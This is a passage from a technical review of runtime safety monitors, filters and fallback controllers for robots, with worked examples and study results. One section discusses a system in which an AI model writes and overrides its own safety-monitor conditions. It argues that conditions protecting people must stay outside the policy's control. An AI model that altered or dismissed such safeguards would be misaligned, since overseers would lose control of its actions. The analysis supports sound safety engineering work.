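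Keeping the brakes on all the time would also cut every path to catastrophe. SMOF rules this out by requiring permissiveness, which means that the monitor must leave the robot able to reach the states its job needs. In the logic that the tool uses, the requirement for a robot that has to move is

AG(EF(moving))

EF(moving) means that some sequence of steps leads from the current state to one in which the robot is moving. AG EF(moving) means that this is true in every state the robot can reach. EF(moving) alone is a weaker requirement, because it has to hold only at the start. A monitor whose only response is an irreversible emergency stop satisfies EF(moving), because the robot can move until the stop, but not AG EF(moving), because the robot cannot move afterwards.

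Neither formula involves time. A monitor that halted the fetching robot for an hour on every trip would satisfy AG(EF(moving)), because the robot could always move again later. Permissiveness therefore rules out dead ends but does not guarantee good availability, so engineers still have to measure availability.

### A robot whose job lies in the warning zone

SMOF originally required every non-catastrophic state to stay reachable from every other, which is stricter than most robots need. For example, a robot that cruises well below its speed limit doesn't need speeds just under the limit, but the program would reject any rule that kept the robot from reaching them.

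Requiring only the safe states to stay reachable does not work for a robot that measures the brightness of airfield lamps. The robot has to move very close to each lamp, which the rule against collisions classifies as a warning state. A monitor that kept the robot out of all warning states would prevent every measurement. Masson, Guiochet and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* to argue that no general definition of permissiveness suits every robot. They have engineers list the states that each function needs, and the program then requires only those states to stay reachable.

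They tested the idea on a factory robot that picks up objects and carries them among human workers. An earlier hazard analysis had produced 13 safety conditions, of which the monitor could handle seven. The new definition changed the results for three of them.

One condition forbids the robot to extend its arm while the base is moving fast. The monitor could brake the base or block the arm. Under the original definition, the program found a single minimal solution, which used both interventions. When the requirement was only that cruising, slow motion, an extended arm and a folded arm stay reachable, the program also found a solution that used the brakes alone. With that solution, the robot could keep using its arm while the monitor braked the base.

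Another condition limits how far the robot may tilt a box it is holding. Braking the arm was not enough, because the gripper could pick up a box when it was already tilted too far. Letting the monitor keep the gripper from closing did not help under the original definition. Under the new definition, the program found a solution that combined the two interventions.

The last condition keeps the robot out of a prohibited zone, and the brakes were the only intervention available for it. They would stop the robot at the edge of the zone and hold it there permanently, so no solution satisfied AG(EF(moving)). Masson and colleagues had to accept the weaker EF(moving), which means an operator has to come and restart the mission. Because the search revealed this limitation before anyone built the robot's monitor, the designers could decide whether to accept it or add another intervention, such as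 steering away.

Each search took less than half a second on an ordinary laptop processor. The list of needed states is harder to get right, especially for an adaptive robot. If engineers list only the 6-newton grip the fetching robot needs with new pads, a rule capping the force at 10 newtons passes the check, and the robot later drops parts when its pads are worn. If they also list the 12-newton grip it needs with worn pads, the program rejects the cap. For a robot that finds its own gait after damage, such a list would be as impractical as the list of approved gaits considered earlier.

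### Slowing down as a person comes closer

A sensor that measures distance, unlike a light curtain, allows a robot to slow as a person approaches and stop only when they reach a distance limit. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) lists this method, called speed and separation monitoring, among the most widely adopted safety mechanisms for robots that share space with people.

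The limit is the protective separation distance, the shortest distance at which the robot can still stop before it hits the person. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* describes how the system recalculates it after every movement of either one. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives it as a sum, here with simplified symbols:

*S* = *H* + *R* + *B* + *U*

*H* is how far the person can walk, at 1.6 metres per second, while the robot reacts and brakes. *R* is how far the robot travels while it reacts, and *B* is how far it travels while it brakes. *U* allows for measurement errors and for a hand or arm that the sensor has not yet detected.

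Suppose the fetching robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. It comes to rest after 0.87 seconds. With *U* set at 10 centimetres,

*S* = 1.39 + 0.20 + 0.33 + 0.10 = 2.02 metres

The same calculation for other speeds gives:

| Speed of the robot (metres per second) | Distance it must keep (metres) |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.07 |
| 1.0 | 2.02 |
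| 0.5 | 1.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Barely moving | 0.42 |

Suppose someone is working 1.2 metres from a four-metre stretch of the robot's route. A monitor that stopped the robot whenever anyone came within 3.07 metres would keep it waiting until that person left. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot can pass at 0.5 metres per second, so the stretch takes eight seconds instead of just under three.

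The method does not cover the end of a delivery, because the robot is not allowed to move within 42 centimetres of a person. It could stand still at that distance while the person takes the part. To move closer, it would need a different safeguard called power and force limiting, which restricts how hard the robot can hit someone.

Like the other physical limits, the separation distance stays valid when the robot's policy changes, but not if its braking changes. If a heavy load reduced the fetching robot's braking from 1.5 to 1 metre per second every second, the robot would need a separation of 2.72 metres when moving at 1 metre per second. A monitor using the old braking figure would let it come 70 centimetres too close.

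How much time the method saves depends on how closely the calculation follows the robot's actual motion. Scalera, Lozer and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics*, compared three versions on a robot arm whose task took 30 seconds without interruption. While the arm worked, 27 volunteers took turns walking in and out of its workspace along a taped line. A depth camera tracked them, and the arm stopped and restarted as the distance required. The versions differed in the stopping time they assumed:

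- The static version always used the arm's worst-case stopping time.
- The search version tried a list of stopping times at each moment and chose the shortest that the arm could manage.
- The optimised version calculated the shortest stopping time directly, within the limits of the arm's joints and motors.

Compared with the static version, the search version cut total task time by 53.0% and the optimised version by 60.7%. The optimised version also stopped the arm 63.7% less often. All three versions assumed that people approach at 1.6 metres per second, so the savings came from a better estimate of how quickly the arm could stop.

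The volunteers kept walking until the arm had finished, which is more disturbance than most workshops would produce. With fewer visitors, the savings would be smaller. The experiment supports varying the distance with the robot's motion, but it did not test whether slowing down gradually works better than stopping, because the arm stopped fully each time.

### Resuming when the reading is safe again

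A speed limit ends when the person walks away, but other responses need a rule for ending them. *Rule-Based Dynamic Safety Monitoring for Mobile Robots* (Adam, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) presents DeROS, a small programming language in which engineers write safety rules separately from the robot's main program. A compiler turns the rules into a monitor. DeROS could slow a robot down, but in most of its tests any broken rule stopped the robot completely.

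*ROSSMARie* (Rizwan, Reichenbach and Krueger, 2023) extended the language so that the monitor keeps checking a rule after it is broken. Once the readings are back in the safe range, the robot resumes its task. The extension also adds responses, including backing away, retracting the arm and making the arm less stiff.

The researchers tested it on Heron, a mobile base with an arm. In a corridor, the monitor used a tilt sensor to tell three obstacles apart. It slowed the robot over a bump until the robot had fully crossed, increased the motor torque on a gentle slope, and made the robot back away from a steep ramp and plan another route. In another test, the robot had to put a block on a table of unknown height. The robot misjudged the height, and its arm began to oscillate when it touched the table. The monitor retracted the arm and changed its control settings, and the robot then tried again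 more carefully. Another rule slowed the arm whenever a person was in the room.

These tests show that a robot can recover from such problems without an operator, but there are too few of them to measure how often recovery fails. *Programming for Reliability and Safety in Robotics* (Rizwan, 2024) also describes two weaknesses. The right recovery depends on the task, since a rule to keep clear of objects makes no sense when the robot has to push one. Rules can also conflict, and the language has no good way to rank them. In the published code for the corridor, for example, one rule increases the torque when the tilt exceeds 10 degrees for four seconds. Another slows the robot and backs it away when the tilt exceeds 20 degrees for four seconds, so a 25-degree ramp triggers both.

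SMOF would usefully complement ROSSMARie, because it merges the rules for different hazards and checks that they are consistent. Rizwan argues that ROSSMARie is meant for unexpected hazards that are hard to model in advance. That is a fair reason for the flexible recovery actions, but engineers could still check the written rules against one another before the robot starts work.

As with the light curtain, automatic resumption is hard to justify when the sensor can lose track of the hazard. A tilt sensor keeps measuring a ramp for as long as the robot is on it, but a camera that detects people may lose someone who crouches behind a bench. A manual reset is often worth the lost time for such hazards. When the robot can resume but no longer has a workable plan, it needs a new one, so Rizwan (2025), in *Safety and Reliability for Autonomous Robots in Dynamic Environments*, connects the fast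 monitor to a slower planning program. The medicine-delivery trial described earlier divided the work in the same way.

### Proving that the response fits the risk

Even a well-designed set of graded responses can fail because of a programming error. Rashid (2026), in *LEANSAFEHRC*, wrote a monitor in Lean 4, a language for both writing programs and checking mathematical proofs about them. The proofs apply to the code that runs, not to a separate model that might differ from it.

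The monitor first assigns a risk level based on the distance between the robot and the person. Excessive speed raises the level to at least "warning", excessive contact force raises it to at least "danger", and an emergency signal raises it to "emergency". The monitor then chooses the least restrictive response that its policy permits:

| Risk level | Permitted responses | Chosen response |
|---|---|---|
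| Safe | All four | Continue |
| Warning | Slow down, protective stop, emergency stop | Slow down |
| Danger | Protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved that, for all readings and thresholds, the monitor selects a permitted response, lets the robot continue unrestricted only when the risk level is "safe", and never restricts the robot more than the policy requires. The monitor also produced the expected responses in seven example situations, from an empty workspace to an emergency signal.

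The proofs rule out a class of software errors, but they assume the thresholds and sensor readings are correct. If the stopping distance were set at 10 centimetres, every theorem would still hold even though the robot would hit people. SMOF's margins and the separation formula address this gap by deriving the threshold from how the robot moves. Rashid leaves the choice of thresholds to whoever installs the monitor, and has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot.

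The policy also permits an emergency stop at every risk level. A harder stop can be more dangerous for a humanoid in mid-step or a car on a motorway, so the table and the proofs would have to change for those cases.

### Who may change the monitor

People wrote the rules for all of these monitors, but in *RoboMATCH* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the AI model that controls the robot also writes the monitor. The model, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, controlled a simulated two-armed robot. In one timed run it took an average of 28 seconds to respond, too long to react to a slipping object. It therefore sends a batch of movements together with conditions for interrupting them, such as "the bottle has shifted more than 25 millimetres in the gripper". A small local program checks the conditions at every step.

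During long movements, the local program interrupts the robot if a condition is met or if a measurement it needs is missing. Interrupting when a measurement is missing is a sensible precaution for any monitor that lets a robot resume, because a missing reading is not evidence that all is well. During short, delicate movements of up to ten steps, the program only records what happens, although lower-level safety checks stay active.

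In five runs of a task with bottles, the monitor interrupted 41 of 155 long movements. The model switched to short movements after 28 of these interruptions and continued with a revised long movement after the other 13. With monitoring, the average score rose from 0.61 to 0.73 on this task and from 0.22 to 0.36 on a tower-building task. These gains are uncertain because there were only five runs per task, and the scores measure task success, not safety.

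Some of the interruptions were false alarms. In a sorting task, the monitor stopped the robot after 9 of 30 planned steps because a watch the robot had already put down seemed to have moved. The model used the camera images to diagnose drift in the tracking software, registered the watch again and resumed the task. In another run, the tracker had confused a white bottle in the gripper with a yellow one nearby, and the model dismissed the affected condition. Both decisions were right, and a person would probably have made them too, but more slowly.

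The arrangement is risky because the same model chooses the movement, sets the threshold and decides whether the alarm was false. If it misreads an image, it could make the same mistake in all three. It can also leave out a condition it needs to monitor. In a packing task, the robot pushed a cardboard box out of place without triggering an alarm, because the model had written conditions about the fingers and a shoe but none about the box moving. The model detected the shift only when it next looked at the images.

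A misplaced box does little harm, so it makes sense to let the model revise conditions that protect only the task. But conditions that protect people must be controlled from outside the policy. *Safe-ROS* (2025) applies this principle to a nuclear inspection robot, using an independent safety system that engineers can verify even though they cannot verify the controller. The policy should not be free to tighten the conditions that protect people either, since a robotaxi that stopped more readily could block more junctions.

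Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, recorded where operators stood over several shifts in two working robot cells and used the results to propose smaller protective zones. The zones shrank by about 17% and productivity rose by 9%. The software only proposes a zone, and people review it during the risk assessment before anyone applies it to the robot.

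The fetching robot's false alarms would continue until such a review was finished. Engineers could shorten the wait by approving a range of grip limits in advance. For example, they could let the limit rise from 10 newtons to at most 15 as the pads wear, provided the robot's policy cannot alter the wear measurement. A technician would have to approve any higher limit.

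## Correcting commands and switching to a backup controller

The monitors in the previous section mostly limit one quantity, such as speed, or block a single movement. A safety filter works on the whole command and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with the closest safe command. If a correction is not enough, a monitor can switch control to a simpler program until the danger has passed. Engineers use both methods to keep the robot working, but the robot can avoid an accident and still fail its task.

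### The closest permitted command

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, *h*(*x*), which measures the safety margin in the robot's current state *x*. It is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter permits a command only if

*ḣ* + *α* × *h*(*x*) ≥ 0

Here *ḣ* is how fast the margin would change under the command, and *α* is a rate the engineers choose. The robot is allowed to reduce a large margin quickly, but it must not reduce the margin any further once none is left.

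Suppose the fetching robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person who is standing still. At a distance *d*, the margin is *d* − 0.5, and it shrinks at the robot's approach speed *v*. With *α* at 1 per second, the inequality becomes

*v* ≤ 1 × (*d* − 0.5)

The robot may approach at up to 1.0 metre per second when it is 1.5 metres away, at up to 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.7 metres away, and not at all when it is 0.5 metres away. If the policy commands 0.8 metres per second, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 1.5 metres but reduces it to 0.2 metres per second at 0.7 metres.

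When the robot can move in several directions, the filter chooses the command *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*_policy‖² while satisfying the inequality. If the robot is 0.7 metres from the person and the policy commands 0.5 metres per second towards them and 0.4 sideways, the filter cuts the speed towards the person to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. *h* can describe dangers other than collisions. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot arm moved an open bag, and without a filter it always lifted the bag and spilled the contents. A filter that switched to a safe controller near the danger hardly let the arm move. The correcting filter removed only the unsafe part of each command, and the arm slid the bag along the table.

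### Filters for vision-language-action models

A VLA outputs movements without calculating distances, so a filter needs another source for its geometry. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called AEGIS that gets this geometry in three steps. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, a detector finds that object in the camera image, and a program uses depth data to fit an ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and *h* is the gap between the two. Correcting a command takes about 0.4 milliseconds.

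Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended the method to obstacles that move and placed five ellipsoids over the gripper, wrist and forearm. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested a filter on a real arm with an obstacle across its direct path in every run. All three used the VLA π0.5:

| Test | Runs with a collision, without and with the filter | Tasks completed, without and with the filter |
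|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulated clutter | 82.9%, 31.1% | 57.8%, 67.5% |
| Agarwal, simulated moving obstacles | 65.6%, 27.3% | 62.9%, 61.4% |
| Huang and colleagues, real arm, sponge into basket | 100%, 0% | 30%, 5% |
| Huang and colleagues, real arm, closing a drawer | 100%, 0% | 45%, 5% |

The filters prevent collisions, but they can help the task or ruin it. In Hu and colleagues' scenes, the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the object the arm was supposed to pick up, so avoiding the collision helped. Even there, success on the longest tasks fell from 54% to 46% with the filter. In Huang and colleagues' test, the policy had learned only the direct path, and the filter forced the arm off it every time.

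Agarwal also tried the filter on a small physical arm. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it.

### Safe but stuck

A filter can trap a robot through geometry alone. If the fetching robot's destination is directly behind a person, the policy commands it to drive straight ahead. The filter reduces the robot's forward speed to zero at the minimum distance, and the command includes no sideways motion that would take it around the person. The robot then stands in front of the person while the policy repeats the same command.

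A learned policy can also fail after the filter has steered the robot away from an obstacle. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS lift the arm to heights that were rare in the training data, where the policy behaved erratically and did not recover. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of runs that avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with one. Most of those runs would otherwise have ended in a collision, so the filter still improved safety, but it leaves a person with many unfinished tasks.

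To address this problem, Huang and colleagues replaced repeated training demonstrations of the direct path with the same number of varied ones, in which the arm curved left, right or over the top. With the filter on, π0.5 then completed 65–90% of the tasks, up from 5%. Varied demonstrations of the sponge task also raised success on the drawer task from 5% to 65%. The filter was still necessary, because without it the retrained policies collided in 20–35% of sponge runs with familiar obstacles and in 50–65% with unfamiliar ones.

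A robot can also brake without leaving its planned path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. Their system turns each batch of planned movements into a path and repeatedly checks whether the robot could still stop along it before reaching anywhere a person could get to. If the check fails, the robot carries out the last stopping plan that passed. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the robot does not give it unfamiliar inputs. In a real sorting task where a person reached into the same workspace, the robot succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with this method, compared with 43% for a filter based on a control barrier function.

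Braking along the path works when the obstacle will soon move away, as a hand would. If the obstacle is a box, the robot would stay stopped until somebody removed it, so the robot has to steer around the box and needs a policy that can continue from the detour.

### What the guarantee assumes

A robot that starts with a positive margin and always obeys the inequality is mathematically guaranteed never to cross the boundary, provided the model of the robot used in the proof is accurate. Wear or a heavy load can make that model wrong.

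Suppose the engineers raise *α* to 2 per second so that the fetching robot works faster. At 1.25 metres from the person, the margin is 0.75 metres and the permitted speed is 1.5 metres per second. With its normal braking of 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.75 metres to stop, so it halts at the 0.5-metre limit. If a heavy load cuts the braking to 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 1.125 metres and stops about 12 centimetres from the person. The filter would still have approved every command. As with the separation distance, the error comes from a change in the braking rather than the policy. The engineers can keep *α* low or measure the braking regularly.

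The inequality may also have no solution. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, then at a distance of 1.5 metres and with *α* back at 1, the robot has to retreat at 0.6 metres per second. If a shelf blocks its retreat, no available command satisfies the inequality. Agarwal's program sends the policy's original command in such cases and records the event. That is convenient for an experiment but a poor default near people, where a robot that can safely stop should brake.

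Perception is another source of error. Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS prevents gripper collisions if the ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. The remaining collisions happened mainly because the system picked the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position or underestimated its size, and sometimes because the filter did not cover part of the arm. Agarwal measured how much protection is lost when an obstacle moves but the filter's estimate of its position is not updated. The filter kept 82% of its benefit after the obstacle moved 25 millimetres, but only 28% after 50 millimetres.

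*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the VLA's own attention, the record of which parts of the image most influence its output, as a source of geometry for the filter. This saves computation if it replaces a separate detector, but if the policy misses an obstacle, the filter may miss it too.

### Switching to a simple controller

The Simplex architecture combines an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. A fast but unverified program sorts the list first, and a checker tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slower program that has been proved correct sorts the list instead. The user always gets a sorted list, usually quickly.

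Checking a robot's command is harder than checking that a list is sorted, so Simplex checks whether the simple controller could still recover the robot after the command. The states from which it could do so form the recoverable region. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software should keep the aircraft within the limits that a simpler second controller can handle. The second controller uses control rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years.

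A Simplex system has three parts, shown here for the fetching robot:

- The advanced controller is the learned policy that drives the robot to the workbench.
- The fallback controller applies full braking.
- The switch checks the state every tenth of a second and gives control to the fallback controller while braking can still prevent a collision.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) use a similar rover in *Neural Simplex Architecture* to show where the switch must act. The braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed and *a* is the braking rate. For the fetching robot at 1.5 metres per second, that is 0.75 metres. The robot covers another 0.15 metres between checks, so the switch must act once an obstacle is closer than 0.9 metres. At 0.8 metres the robot could still brake in time, but by the next check it would have only 0.65 metres left, which is less than its braking distance.

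The recoverable region, like the humanoid's safe-stoppable envelope, does not change when the policy is updated, which makes Simplex attractive for robots that learn. Worn brakes would shrink the region, though, and Simplex would then switch to the backup controller too late.

Some robots spend much of their working time outside any useful recoverable region. Braking is a good fallback on a flat floor, but the humanoid described earlier could not safely stop while reaching over a conveyor. Aircraft have the same difficulty near the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that uses a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up, to keep aircraft from hitting the ground. The manoeuvre needs height to complete, so the system must switch to it before the aircraft is too low.

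Engineers disagree about how much to verify. Some put most of their effort into verifying the fallback controller and the switch, while others do not assume that the fallback controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace advance proof of that controller's safety with checks during operation. They proved that groups of simulated F-16 aircraft under neural-network control would not collide, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands. This approach allows much more capable fallback controllers, such as one that steers around an obstacle, but the check must be correct and finish in time on every step.

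### Handing control back

According to Phan and colleagues, once the fallback controller takes over in the traditional version of Simplex, it keeps control permanently. That is acceptable for an aircraft that can land using its fallback controller. But the fetching robot would stand in the aisle until someone restarted it, and its delivery would fail.

Phan and colleagues propose two rules for returning control. The first simulates the advanced controller for a short time ahead and returns control if it would not trigger the switch again. The second waits until the robot is a set distance inside the boundary. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, express the second rule with barrier functions. If the margin *h* can shrink by at most *λ* in one step, then:

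- the fallback controller takes over when *h* < *λ*
- the advanced controller returns when *h* > *m* × *λ*, with *m* greater than 1

With *λ* at 10 centimetres and *m* at 5, the fallback controller takes over below 10 centimetres and the policy resumes control above 50. The gap has the same purpose as ThriftyDAgger's second threshold, but it requires the fallback controller to have a way to increase the margin. A fallback that only brakes may leave the robot permanently stopped 5 centimetres from a shelf, whereas one that backs away can move far enough for the policy to resume control.

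The policy may then drive straight back to the shelf. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain it while the fallback controller is in charge, using the commands the policy would have sent and penalising those that would have taken the robot out of the recoverable region. Training the policy to copy the fallback controller's commands seems to work less well. In a test with an inverted pendulum, policies trained that way still produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, while policies trained with penalties produced none.

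### Recovering after an anomaly

Filters and Simplex need a definition of danger. When a monitor detects only that something looks unusual, the robot can try a few general remedies, starting with the cheapest. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, tested three in a fixed order:

1. The robot pauses for four or five seconds, in case a person's hand is blocking the view.
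2. It shifts its arm by about two centimetres and looks again.
3. It moves to a starting position like those that led to success before, and begins again.

The detector compares each camera image with images from normal runs. The robot tries the next remedy only if the anomaly persists. The researchers tested the system on two robot arms, one reaching for a door handle and the other putting an object in a bowl. During the tests, the researchers covered the camera, blocked the target or moved the bowl.

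| Task | Success without anomalies | With anomalies, no recovery | With anomalies and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a door handle | 64% of 25 runs | 0% of 20 | 75% of 20 |
| Placing an object in a bowl | 56% of 25 runs | 48% of 25 | 60% of 25 |

The door-handle result is convincing, but the bowl result is a difference of three runs, which could easily be chance. In the bowl task, the policy already coped with many of the disturbances, typically by moving slowly until they had passed, and most of its remaining failures were ordinary mistakes, such as letting go too early.

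Starting again was the most useful remedy. In the door-handle test it worked in 9 of 42 attempts, compared with 3 of 48 for pausing and 3 of 45 for shifting the arm. These low rates partly reflect false alarms, often caused by images blurred by the robot's own movement. Santhanam and colleagues report that the robot sometimes began a recovery when it could have carried on, but they did not count how often. A separate test of the door-handle detector gives some idea, since about 26% of the images it flagged were normal. It also missed 18% of the anomalous ones. A needless restart does more harm than a needless pause, because it throws away a good attempt instead of delaying it by a few seconds.

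The missed anomalies were more serious, because most of the remaining failures in the door-handle test were collisions with the handle that the detector had not flagged. The remedies also involve movement, and the researchers kept the shift small partly to avoid new collisions. A physical limit should therefore stay active during recovery near people.

### A fast alarm and a slower judgement

A robot could avoid many needless recoveries if it could work out whether an anomaly matters. A plastic bag blowing across the aisle and a child's ball may look equally unusual, but a child may be running after the ball. Language models can draw on this general knowledge, but they are slow. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha and colleagues, 2024) therefore pairs a language model with a faster detector. The detector flags the anomaly and gives the language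 model time to judge whether the robot needs to respond.

A mild response can give the fetching robot that time. Suppose the detector flags an object two metres ahead while the robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second. If the robot keeps its speed, it must start braking after 0.8 seconds. If it immediately slows to 0.3 metres per second, it has about five seconds before it must stop. A language model that answers in three seconds could then clear the robot to continue, so a false alarm would cause a short slowdown instead of a halt. If no answer arrives in time, the robot stops, as it would have without the model.

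The 2026 system RoboMATCH, described earlier, divides the work similarly, but its model responds so slowly that the fetching robot would have to stop and wait. Under this arrangement, the language model also never assesses an anomaly that the fast detector misses, and it may classify a dangerous one as harmless. It is safest to let the model's answer cancel a precaution triggered only by novelty, but not a stop triggered by a distance limit.

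### Working around a failed part

When a sensor breaks or an arm locks, pausing and retrying cannot fix it, so the robot needs another way to do the job. Engineers can prepare several in advance. *MROS* (Bozhinoski, Garzon Oviedo and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. One of its robots has two arms on a mobile base and builds a pyramid of wooden blocks. If an arm bumps lightly into something, an internal safety function locks the arm, and the original program can't finish the pyramid.

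MROS stores a model of the robot's functions and the alternative designs that can deliver each one. The normal design for picking and placing blocks uses both arms, which together reach the whole workspace. The alternative uses one arm and drives the base closer to any block that is out of reach. The system switches between them in a loop:

1. It monitors the running programs and measures such as energy use and the risk of hitting a person.
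2. It works out which functions have failed and which designs are still available.
3. It chooses the best available design that meets the required levels of safety and energy use.
4. It stops the programs that the new design does not need and starts or adjusts the others.

The backup often does the job less well. In one example, a mobile robot navigates with a laser scanner at up to 0.5 metres per second. Its backup uses a camera, moves at no more than 0.3 metres per second and keeps a wider margin around obstacles. Deliveries would take longer, but the robot would not have to wait for a new scanner.

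Reconfiguration can also defeat the purpose of a stop. The locked arm may have hit a block or somebody's shoulder, and a program that carries on with the other arm does not distinguish the two. Driving the base would also sweep the locked arm through space that the original risk assessment may have treated as empty. The robot should therefore switch designs only after a separate check that nobody is touching it, and it should then use speed and distance limits that fit the new way of moving. It also needs a stable state to wait in while its programs restart. A wheeled base can stand still, but a walking robot has to keep its balance program running.

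## Warnings, and how people respond to frequent alarms and stops

When a robot cannot correct a problem or work around it, it can still call on a person. A warning lets the work continue, and the time, attention and action it needs depend on its purpose:

| Purpose | Time it needs | Whose attention it needs | Action it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell bystanders what the robot will do ("turning left") | A few seconds before the movement | People busy with something else, often without training | Keep clear |
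| Tell an operator that the robot may be failing ("grip force is high") | Long enough to look and find the cause | Someone whose job includes watching the robot | Check, then help or pause the robot |
| Ask a person to decide ("is it safe to cross?") | As long as the answer takes, while the robot waits somewhere safe | Someone who is free to answer | Choose one of the options |

### Lights, speech and projections for bystanders

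People are poor at guessing a robot's next move from its path alone. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), Cohen, Bharath and colleagues showed 210 people short online videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and asked what it would do next. Without a signal, about 14% of answers were right, roughly the same as random guessing among the six options. Body movements such as leaning or crouching raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and written text to 88%. When the first signal was lights, speech or text, adding a second that agreed with it did not make people's answers more accurate.

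These figures are probably too high for a real workshop. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, tested a wheeled robot with 97 people online and 139 visitors to a Munich museum. The robot signalled with either a strip of lights or a small humanoid mounted on top, which spoke and gestured. On average, people interpreted the signals correctly 65% of the time online but 35% in the museum, even though the visitors had come to watch the robot, and screens kept most distractions away.

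The right signal also depends on the message. Only 33% of people understood that the robot was about to turn when a yellow light swept along the strip like a car's indicator, while 77% understood when the humanoid pointed and announced the turn (Cramér's *V*, an effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.48). The gap was smaller for an error, which 77% recognised from a pulsing red light and 91% from speech and gestures (*V* = 0.21). But the robot pulsed the same red light when an obstacle blocked its way, so a bystander could not tell from the light whether to call a technician or move the obstacle.

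A robot can also project its planned route onto the floor. *Methods of Generating Emotional Movements and Methods of Transmitting Behavioral Intentions*, a review, describes experiments in which people walked past a robot and predicted its position. It reports that simple displays, such as an arrow or a pair of eyes, suited quick reactions to the robot's next movement, while a drawn route suited people who needed more exact information to avoid a collision. Projection can also show whom a robot is addressing. In *A projection-based approach for clarifying interaction partners in human-robot communication*, people identified the intended person more clearly from a floor projection than from the direction the robot was facing, a large effect (|*δ*| = 0.87).

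Bystanders may respond to a signal even when they are busy. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a robot met pedestrians head-on in a hallway and used its movement to show which side it would pass on. The signal still improved how people moved when they had a second task to do, although they no longer rated the signalling robot differently from one that gave no signal. Ratings and comprehension tests are weaker evidence of safety than movement. *See Something, Say Something* (2026) reports 85% understanding of a mobile robot's hazard warnings, but its participants only watched and never had to get out of the way.

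### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm for an operator has a different problem, because hazards are rare and even a good monitor will raise many more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 1 robot cycle in 1,000 is hazardous, where a cycle is one complete repetition of the job, such as a delivery. The monitor catches 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 2% of safe cycles. In 100,000 cycles:

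- 100 cycles are hazardous, and the monitor catches 99 of them.
- 99,900 cycles are safe, and the monitor raises an alarm in 1,998 of them.

Of the 2,097 alarms, 99 are real, which is 4.7% or about 1 in 21. In general,

*P*(hazard | alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of cycles that are hazardous, *d* is the share of hazards that the monitor catches and *f* is the share of safe cycles with a false alarm. At 500 cycles a shift, the operator would get about ten false alarms every shift and a real one every other shift.

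Catching the last 1% of hazards would hardly change the proportion of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would make about one alarm in three real. The monitor could also run a second test before alerting anyone. If this test confirmed 95% of real alarms and only 5% of false ones, nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real, but the monitor would miss five more hazards in 100,000 cycles. This calculation assumes that the two tests make independent errors, which is doubtful if both use the same camera.

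*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) made this argument about collision warnings in cars. In air traffic control, experts reviewed 315 alerts about possible collisions from a West African control system over 11 months and classified 313 as false (*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, 2024). The proportion varies widely between systems. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at US en-route centres were nuisance alerts.

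### What false alarms do to people

Frequent false alarms can make people slower to act on real ones. Alarm systems depend on two habits that researchers distinguish as compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is getting on with other work while it is silent.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested the effects of false alarms and missed failures on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. These failures occurred in 40 of 80 trials. Each student had no alarm, a perfect alarm, one that added 32 false alarms, or one that missed 32 of the 40 failures.

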